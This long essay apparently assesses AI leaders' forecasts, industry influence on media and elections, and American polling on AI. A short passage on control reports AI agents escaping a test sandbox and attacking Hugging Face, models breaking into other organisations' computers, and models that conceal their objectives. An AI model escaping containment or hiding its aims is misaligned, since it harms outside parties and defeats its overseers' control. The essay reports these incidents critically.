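Sceptics have made some bad predictions too. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers prizes for solving the Millennium problems, said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. AI solved one 15 months later. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's GPT-4, released 14 months later, could easily answer questions of that kind.

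Gary Marcus's sceptical forecasts also held up. On 1 January 2025, he predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year and that profits from AI models would stay modest or non-existent.

Some of the best-known sceptical claims can't yet be judged right or wrong. LeCun told Barfield in early 2025 that we wouldn't reach human-level AI "by just scaling up" language models, and most of the academics in a survey Barfield cites agreed. They gave no date, and it's unclear what "just" excludes. Developers now train their models heavily on problems with checkable answers and run thousands of copies together, so if they succeed, LeCun could say that it took more than scale.

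The leaders predicted AI capabilities months too early, while the most confident sceptics were wrong about whether AI could develop them at all. There is little sign here that the leaders overstated AI's power.

### Medicine, science and profits

Geoffrey Hinton, then working for Google, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The best evidence on breast cancer screening now comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. For every 1,000 women with cancer, doctors could treat 67 more of them early, with no increase in false alarms.

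The women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this difference could be due to chance. ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. This is an excellent result for patients, and it came from a system that helps radiologists, whereas Hinton had expected one that replaced them.

Drug development has been slower than leaders hoped. In January 2025 Hassabis, who also runs the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later his target was the end of 2026. The experts on LEAP expected AI-discovered drugs to make up only 1.6% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, rising to 25% by 2040. Several pointed out that a drug typically takes more than ten years to test and approve, and that better AI models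 can do little to shorten that time.

In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. If AI helps a biologist think of ten experiments in the time it used to take to think of two, the biologist still has to run them.

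Google and Google DeepMind carried out this survey with a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so two of the three organisations had an interest in the answer. People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so AI probably no longer slows programmers down, but they might still misjudge its effect. Anthropic's staff typically estimated that AI quadrupled their output, but the company cited METR's research when it warned that this was probably too high.

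Altman wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. Some benefits don't appear in profits, for instance when competition leads companies to pass savings on to customers. But if agents had transformed most companies in 2025, more than 37% would presumably have reported an effect by the following summer.

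The measured benefits have been smaller and arrived later than leaders suggested, though some are impressive. In January 2026, Fortune similarly judged Amodei largely accurate about AI's capabilities but less accurate about its effects.

### Jobs

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.2% that month and 4.3% in March 2026. The one-year forecast therefore looks wrong, but the five-year forecast runs until May 2030. Mustafa Suleyman predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, a period that ends in 2027.

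An overall unemployment rate could hide a fall in employment among the young workers Amodei was talking about. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for one in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Those affected included software developers and customer service agents. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline.

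A 13% relative fall is serious for people looking for those jobs, but it is far from half. AI may not have caused all of it, because technology companies overhired during the pandemic and higher interest rates then discouraged further hiring. In a separate 2025 study, Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release.

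Employers' reactions have also varied. Ravi Kumar, chief executive of the technology services company Cognizant, told Kahn that the company was hiring more graduates than ever because they learn quickly and AI makes them as productive as experienced staff. Cognizant sells help with adopting AI, so he has an interest in making this claim.

Axios reported that when Altman admitted misjudging white-collar work, he added that OpenAI's leaders had been right about the technology. The code forecast went wrong in a similar way. Leaders see what a model can do in their own offices, where everyone is keen to use it, and may underestimate how long an insurance company will take to reorganise its claims department. This error makes both AI's benefits and its harms look closer than they are. If Amodei's forecast had job losses coming too soon, it was too gloomy, so it can't count as part of a rosy picture.

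### Assurances about control

In the same March 2025 conversation, Amodei said that Anthropic's safety commitments had "so far, fingers crossed" held up pretty well. Less than a year later, the company replaced some of its binding commitments with recommendations. His statement may have been accurate at the time, but it was a poor guide to what followed.

He was franker about the models. He told the audience that developers don't truly know what a model can do until a million people are using it. He also warned that Anthropic's models might, within that year, become able to help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. Two months later, the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that risk. Anthropic was judging its own model, but the warning was specific and well timed.

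Mark Zuckerberg described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", but by October 2026 Anthropic was warning investors about models that conceal their objectives. Altman's forecast that superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable" is harder to check, since he didn't say what would count as unmanageable.

The clearest failures concern containment. A company that tests a model's hacking skills in a closed environment relies on the model not getting out. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, and four of Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month, after they disclosed such incidents. Disclosure can make an honest company look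 worse than one that never noticed an escape or never mentioned it.

Leaders have overestimated AI's dangers as well as underestimated them. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Leaders' errors about containment, however, have mostly been too optimistic.

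### Leaders and expert panels

In March 2025, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work a person can do. The experts on the LEAP panel expect something similar much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked them about AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. They thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

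Independent forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, so this gap of about two decades is not strong evidence of exaggeration. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records, to predict events over the following years. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%.

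The pattern continued in 2026. In spring, the LEAP experts' median prediction was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours. Since 2025 the experts have also raised their estimates of how much AI will change society by 2040, which brings them closer to the leaders' predictions.

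The experts are less sure than the leaders that the change will be good. In the same survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

Amodei doesn't sound more hopeful than the panel about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the next survey, from May and June 2026. The typical expert saw a 10% chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period this century if it advances rapidly by 2030, and a 2% chance if it advances slowly. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, counting misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the models themselves. His estimate covers more kinds of disaster than the panel's question did, so the numbers can't be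 compared directly.

### Wording, selection and hindsight

Small changes in wording can determine whether a prediction counts as correct. Amodei's remark, quoted by Barfield, that artificial general intelligence "could come as early as 2026" can't turn out to be false, because "could" also allows for 2046. Careful forecasters also have trouble with wording. The LEAP experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after a reader complained. The expected share of a panel that will choose an outcome can differ a lot from the probability of that outcome. For example, if everyone on a jury expects three of its twelve members to vote for acquittal, that doesn't mean the defendant has a 25% chance of being acquitted.

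Which predictions are counted matters just as much. If half of an executive's 40 forecasts come true, an admirer can accurately list ten hits and a critic can accurately list ten misses. People also tend to remember the boldest forecasts, which are the most likely to fail. It would be fairer to collect every forecast a person made over several years before checking any outcomes, but nobody seems to have done this for AI leaders.

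How accurate leaders' predictions seem depends on when they are judged. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks when well-known forecasters expected artificial general intelligence. During 2025, nearly all of those who changed their minds moved their dates later, and between January and April 2026 all of them moved their dates earlier. A critic judging the executives' predictions at the end of 2025 would have found them overexcited. After the mathematical results of that autumn, the same executives look far-sighted, and it is easy to forget how few people expected those results, even at OpenAI.

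Deadlines create another bias. Predictions about capability often come due within a year or two, while the grandest promises about benefits have distant deadlines or none. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, for example, starts the clock only once powerful AI exists. These are some of the predictions still open in December 2026:

| Speaker | Made | Prediction | Due |
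| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI may do most or all coding | January 2027 |
| Altman | June 2025 | Robots may do tasks in the physical world | 2027 |
| Suleyman | Early 2026 | AI automates most white-collar tasks | 2027 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | Models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 2027 to 2029 |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | May 2030 |
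| Vinod Khosla, investor | 2025 | AI can do 80% of the work in most jobs | 2030 |
| Hassabis | April 2025 | AI may help end all disease | About 2035 |

Leaders' success in predicting capabilities is therefore not much reason to trust their promises of cures. They have known a lot about what their models would soon be able to do, but much less about how quickly hospitals, employers and regulators would respond. The best support for the third premise comes from cases where leaders predicted that AI's benefits would arrive early or vouched for their own containment. Their forecasts of AI's power provide very little support for it, and the public would have done better to believe those forecasts than to dismiss them.

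## How company messages reach the public

The fourth premise is that the public hears the companies' account and believes it. Few people read chief executives' essays or stock prospectuses. Most learn about AI from the news, social media, advertisements, election campaigns and their own use of chatbots. AI companies control some of these channels but only appear in others, so people may hear a lot from the companies without hearing mostly good news about AI.

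### Who speaks in the news

Many of the people quoted in American coverage of AI work for technology companies. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the New York Times' articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people they quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Of everyone the articles mentioned, 61% worked in the industry and only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. The newspaper tended to call company employees "AI experts", but it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert" and usually presented academics and campaigners as sceptics.

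Barakat's study covers three months of one newspaper, and it doesn't show what the quoted sources said. Suppose two executives in an article warn that AI will cause mass unemployment, and a professor says they are exaggerating. By Barakat's count, two thirds of the article's sources would come from the industry, but only the professor is reassuring.

Companies were prominent in AI news well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles focused on new products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, almost twice as many as relied on academics, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk. The British study counted articles and Barakat counted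 people, so the two figures don't show that the industry's share has doubled.

Reporters depend on companies partly because companies decide who can try a new model early and who can interview the chief executive. If a developer gives five reporters a model on Monday and bars them from publishing until Thursday, those five can have long articles ready for the launch, while other reporters rewrite the press release. A university scientist who hasn't used the model can't tell either group much about it.

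Newspapers have also cut specialist reporting, which Brennen cited as part of the background to the British findings. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* describes generalists with little expertise doing more of the reporting on science and technology. A generalist with three hours to write a story will welcome an announcement that comes with quotations, pictures and a clear claim.

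Many news organisations do business with AI companies. A Columbia Journalism Review report, based on 134 interviews at 35 news organisations, examined the news industry's dependence on technology companies for AI. Some publishers, including News Corp and the Financial Times, license their articles to OpenAI, while the New York Times has been suing it since 2023. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to help pay for new Axios newsrooms in four cities, although Axios has since published many unflattering stories about AI companies.

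Giving journalists access doesn't guarantee favorable coverage. In February 2023 Kevin Roose of the New York Times tried Microsoft's new Bing chatbot before most people could use it, and it told him to leave his wife. The transcript became one of the most famous articles about AI that year.

### The tone of the coverage

The newest large study of tone is Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*. They used 8,924 articles about AI from 12 major English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models labelled each article as positive, neutral or negative and identified its moral, such as "new technology needs careful oversight". For comparison, the models also labelled 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same search but weren't really about AI. (Some were about Air India.)

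| Region | Negative articles about AI | Negative articles about other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

North American outlets were more than twice as likely as other outlets to cover AI negatively, but their coverage was more negative in general, and they were less negative about AI than about other subjects. They were also about 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson from a story about AI. That gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for the outlets' general negativity.

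About two thirds of the articles were neutral or positive, so these results don't suggest a press campaign against AI. They also don't suggest that American readers were getting the companies' optimism unchanged. Stories about health care and finance were more favourable than those about politics or entertainment. The sample ends in September 2024, so it doesn't include coverage of the fights over data centres or the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

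Tone is a poor measure of quality, because a gloomy article can confuse readers about what AI does as easily as a cheerful one. David Reid, a professor of artificial intelligence at Liverpool Hope University, gave media reporting on AI about two out of ten because journalists treat AI as a single thing. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* found some support for this criticism in the research.

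### ChatGPT and the Altman affair

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) traced the excitement over chatbots from company websites to technology celebrities to the press. The material included archived pages from six companies, posts by and interviews with prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024.

OpenAI's landing page invited visitors to "Ask me anything", which made ChatGPT sound like an encyclopedia, but at the time it couldn't look anything up and often invented facts. Musk then praised it as "scary good", and Bill Gates announced that the age of AI had begun. Journalists wrote headlines about an "arms race" between technology companies. Bareis found that the newspaper used the language of battle more than the chief executives did. Sundar Pichai of Google told Roose that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race".

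So reporters added hype of their own to what companies told them, but the picture wasn't rosy, because they made AI seem more frightening as well as more exciting. Bareis interpreted these texts rather than counting anything, and chose articles that focused on what chatbots could do. Bareis also blames readers for being a complicit audience, but the study has no evidence about them.

Social media lets people in the industry reach the public without going through a reporter. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and rehired him five days later. For *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X, and closely read some of the most popular. On LinkedIn, many people described Altman as a lone genius, and one compared him to Hercules. Others argued that governments didn't understand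 AI and that the technology community should govern itself.

Stanusch and Rogers found more dissent on X than on LinkedIn, with people calling for governments to step in and criticising the dominance of white men in the industry. They concluded that the industry's monopoly over the future was "not (yet) complete". But they searched LinkedIn for Altman's name, whereas on X they started with people at organisations they had found by googling phrases such as "AI justice" and "AI harms". That method would find critics on any platform, so the sampling may explain much of the difference. People also use LinkedIn to look for jobs, which may discourage them from insulting a famous chief executive there.

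### Advertisements, paid creators and company-owned media

A company has the most control over a message when it pays for it. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, a 60-second spot in February 2025, ran through human inventions from fire onwards and ended with ChatGPT. It made the same appeal to history as Altman's essays, to an audience of over 100 million. Product advertisements usually make small claims, such as that a chatbot can help with a recipe. They leave out the risks, but viewers know who paid for them. Frontier developers may be less skilled at communications than their larger rivals. Paul Argenti, an expert on corporate reputation, told Axios that Google and Microsoft have "more savvy" communications strategies.

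Other advertisements promote a policy instead of a product. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, a nonprofit that wanted federal rules for AI instead of state ones. Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the group was spending tens of millions of dollars to promote data centres and said it had $50 million in reserve. Ecarma writes for a newsletter that opposes the group's wealthy backers, but the group's own posts also show it promoting data centres. One post said "Data centers are not evil" and described them as "job providers". This message is optimistic, but the group has probably been losing the argument if it has to deny that data centres are evil.

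Audiences can't discount a paid message if they don't know that anyone paid for it. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts contained no disclosure, but in one the influencer admitted that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. In May the Tech Oversight Project (2026), citing an investigation by WIRED, accused the same nonprofit of courting left-leaning lifestyle and family influencers on TikTok and Instagram without disclosing the funding.

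Both accounts come from groups that campaign against technology companies, and most of the payments in the first are inferred from patterns in the posts. If the accounts are accurate, these campaigns are a better example of misleading the public than any executive's speech, because a parent watching a family blogger has no reason to suspect a company's influence, whereas people listening to Altman can make some allowance for his interests.

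Companies and investors have also bought media outlets. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acquired the podcast network Turpentine in 2025, and OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show popular in Silicon Valley, in April 2026. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns both X and an AI developer. Jacob Coxon's resignation post still spread widely on X, perhaps because it criticised two of Musk's competitors.

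Company research also reaches the public as news. OpenAI's study of jobs at risk and Google's survey of scientists both gave journalists figures that are hard to get elsewhere. The companies chose which questions to research, though the findings may be sound.

### Election money

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates. The largest network is Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman of OpenAI co-founded to push for light regulation and one national set of rules. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the network had $125 million in funding from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders.

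A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given that arm $40 million, so an AI company is paying for political messages about the need to restrain AI companies. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

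AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had accused technology companies of saying one thing and lobbying for another. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

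Very little of this money seems to have paid for messages about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention it. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or attacked Donald Trump depending on the audience. The Texas Tribune (2026) also noticed that advertisements in Texas often didn't mention AI. These advertisements could affect AI policy by changing who sits in Congress, but they could hardly make anyone more optimistic about the technology.

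The networks also avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most in any such race, supporting Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina, but she lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent in competitive races backed losing candidates, though about two thirds of their combined $250 million came from crypto.

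People could easily confuse the $79 million with campaigns' spending on election advertisements made with AI tools. Those advertisements mostly supported Republicans and weren't meant to promote AI. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) tallied this spending in early September, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a higher figure in October.

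### Critics, workers and users

The industry's opponents also paid for advertisements. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account. It reported that these cost about $60 million by some estimates, and found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep using this message, and its count includes advertisements about subjects such as online child safety. But Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also concluded that anger over data centres had helped shape important races. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

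Unions reach people who don't read AI newsletters. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. People following the strike heard about AI mainly as a threat to jobs. Departing employees such as Coxon have a different advantage, because reporters can quote them as insiders without relying on a company's press office.

People can also check some claims for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about restaurants in their own town and gets three invented ones will learn more about how far to trust "Ask me anything" than they would from most articles. But they can't learn from ordinary use whether a more powerful model would escape its test environment. People can also use AI without accepting the companies' account of it. Axios mentioned a 20-year-old student in North Carolina who felt she had to learn to use AI for her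 career, even if it conflicted with her ethics.

Chatbots are becoming a source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who got news from one each week had doubled in a year, but only to 6%. If that share keeps growing, more people will ask an AI company's product whether AI is dangerous.

### Where the optimistic account dominates

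Americans hear a great deal from AI companies, but the overall picture of AI they get is probably not mainly rosy. Optimism dominates in paid posts, issue advertising and, judging by one episode, LinkedIn. News stories quote company people heavily, but the coverage is fairly cautious. In the 2026 campaigns, voters may well have heard more attacks on AI than praise for it, because the industry's own political committees often avoided the subject.

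The balance is different in Chinese state-aligned media. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study that found consistent optimism and national pride in this coverage and almost no mention of risk. This optimism comes from outlets close to the state, so developers' incentives may have little to do with it.

In the United States, companies' influence is probably strongest when the subject is their own safeguards. A reporter who wants a second opinion on whether AI will take people's jobs can call many economists, but few people outside a company have seen its safety tests.

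## What the public believes about AI and whom it trusts

Americans hear a great deal from AI companies, but the fourth premise also requires that they believe what they hear. If they had accepted a rosy picture, they would presumably feel good about AI, expect it to help them and trust the companies that make it. American polls mostly find the opposite. The polls are much less informative about how well people understand AI, because pollsters ask for opinions far more often than they test knowledge.

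### Feelings

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited, more concerned, or both equally. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that in June 2026, when 3,488 adults answered, 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited.

In 2021, only 37% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew described AI a little differently that year, but the 2022 results were almost the same. The concerned share then rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The overall share has barely changed since, but it kept rising among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

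Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared surveys by five pollsters that use random samples. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can go badly wrong. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a random sample. These are 2026 results from four of the five pollsters:

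| Pollster and date | Adults | Question, in short | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited? | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 3,270 | More harm or more good? | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | More harm or more good? | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February to March | 1,330 | Good or bad for the country over ten years? | 42% | 17% |

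Quinnipiac's positive share is almost four times Gallup's, even though both asked about harm and good. Gallup offered a middle answer, which many people choose when they can. So Pew's 9% doesn't mean that only 9% of Americans see any good in AI. Still, negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every poll, and strong feelings are mostly negative. The fifth pollster, Ipsos, surveyed 2,545 adults in October, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good".

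Other polls, including the NBC News poll of voters from March, point in the same direction. An index from Axios and the polling firm CivicScience stood at 42 out of 100 in October, though a single score is harder to interpret than the share of people who gave each answer. Gallup's trend differs from Pew's. In Gallup's polling, attitudes had improved for two years before the share of people who see more harm than good in AI rose from 31% to nearly 40% in 2026, Semafor reported.

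Much of this is wariness rather than hatred. In a poll that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%).

Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said so, and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew found 63% in February, and the Economist and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) held this view in the AP-NORC poll.

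In September, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That may be true, but a person can be somewhat concerned about a plane crash while thinking it extremely unlikely.

People also give different answers when they can choose among many dangers. In November and December 2025, YouGov showed 51,993 people a list of 20 possible harms from AI in a survey for Anthropic (2026). Of these people, 64% were worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. They chose crime, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

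### Trust

In the same survey, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest share for any institution on Anthropic's list. The federal government got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic has no obvious reason to invent a figure that embarrasses AI companies, although the result does fit its calls for regulation. The bigger weakness is that the respondents came from YouGov's online panel, not a random sample, so the margin of error of 0.6 percentage points overstates the survey's precision.

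Random samples give similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The overall share was the same in 2024, but it has since fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

In Gallup's May survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. That is higher than Anthropic's 15%, but Gallup asked about businesses in general. Pew's latest result on the subject, published on 4 December in *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026), is that few Americans have confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's best interests.

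People who distrust companies don't necessarily trust anyone else. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither, which was the most common answer.

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that most of them distrusted all nine executives on the list. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%. TechSpot reported that 31% trusted Sam Altman, 29% trusted Mark Zuckerberg and 24% trusted Dario Amodei.

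Amodei talks about AI's dangers more than most executives, yet he did worse than Zuckerberg, which may partly be because fewer people have heard of him. The poll apparently had no "don't know" option, since the shares who trusted and distrusted Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk add up to exactly 100% for each man. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have picked "don't trust".

Pollsters don't appear to have asked Americans directly whether AI companies exaggerate AI's benefits or hide its risks. General distrust of the companies is weak evidence that people think so, because they may distrust them for other reasons. A nurse might believe Altman when he says AI will transform medicine, but still not trust him with patients' records.

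### Expectations

Americans are most pessimistic about jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, nearly 80% expected fewer jobs and 6% expected more.

People are somewhat more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. In February, 40% told Pew that AI would affect society negatively over the next 20 years, and 16% said positively. When Pew asked about the effect on them personally, 31% expected it to be negative and 23% positive.

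Americans come closest to sharing the companies' hopes when it comes to health. In Anthropic's survey, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI, well ahead of anything else on a list of 17. But when Pew asked Americans in 2024 what they expected, less than half (44%) said AI would have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, though far fewer expected it to help the country as a whole. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* found Americans divided about AI's effect on health care.

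There is much less good polling on when people expect human-level AI. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, Americans who thought it would happen at all gave a median estimate of about five years. The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 is much later, but it refers to a more demanding standard than the public may have had in mind. Still, the public doesn't seem to think human-level AI is far off. In Quinnipiac's March survey, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

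### Knowledge

Tests of what Americans know about AI mostly cover how it works and where companies use it, not what it can do. In December 2022 Pew asked 11,004 adults to identify uses of AI in everyday life, such as product recommendations and spam filters. Only 30% got all six questions right. In May 2023 Pew asked a different sample how systems like ChatGPT produce answers, and 32% knew that these systems rely on patterns learned from large amounts of text.

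In a 2025 poll for the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 28% said that a chatbot predicts which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database. People who make this mistake may trust chatbots too much, because a database wouldn't invent a court case or a restaurant, as a chatbot can. So someone can be pessimistic about AI's effect on the country and still be too ready to believe what a chatbot tells them about their medication.

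Anthropic came closer to asking about current abilities. It gave people 14 workplace tasks and asked how well AI could do each today. About 75% said AI was at least as good as a person at research, but only 44% said the same of service and support. These answers can't be marked right or wrong, because "research" might mean finding a good hotel or discovering a drug, and Anthropic didn't compare the answers with any test results.

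Many Americans probably underestimate what the best AI models can do. In February 2026, 51% of adults told Pew that they didn't use chatbots, and only 24% used them daily. Most chatbot users have never had a reason to try them on advanced mathematics or a long programming project, where AI has improved most. But the same people may also overestimate how reliable AI is at simple tasks. Because a person can make both mistakes at once, asking whether the public thinks too highly of AI overall isn't very useful.

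People seem to overestimate how many jobs AI has already taken. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios pointed out that the actual share of job losses from AI is probably smaller.

That comparison is a bit unfair to the respondents, however, because most people know a lot of workers. Suppose each person knows 100 workers, and AI has replaced 0.3% of all workers, spread evenly. The chance of knowing at least one of them is:

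1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

So 27% of young people could be telling the truth even if AI had replaced only about one worker in 300. Some may also be wrong about why a friend was dismissed. The figure would be alarming only if someone mistook it for the share of people who lost their own jobs.

### AI experts and the public

In 2024 Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It recruited the experts mainly from authors and speakers at AI conferences.

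| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be good for the country over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
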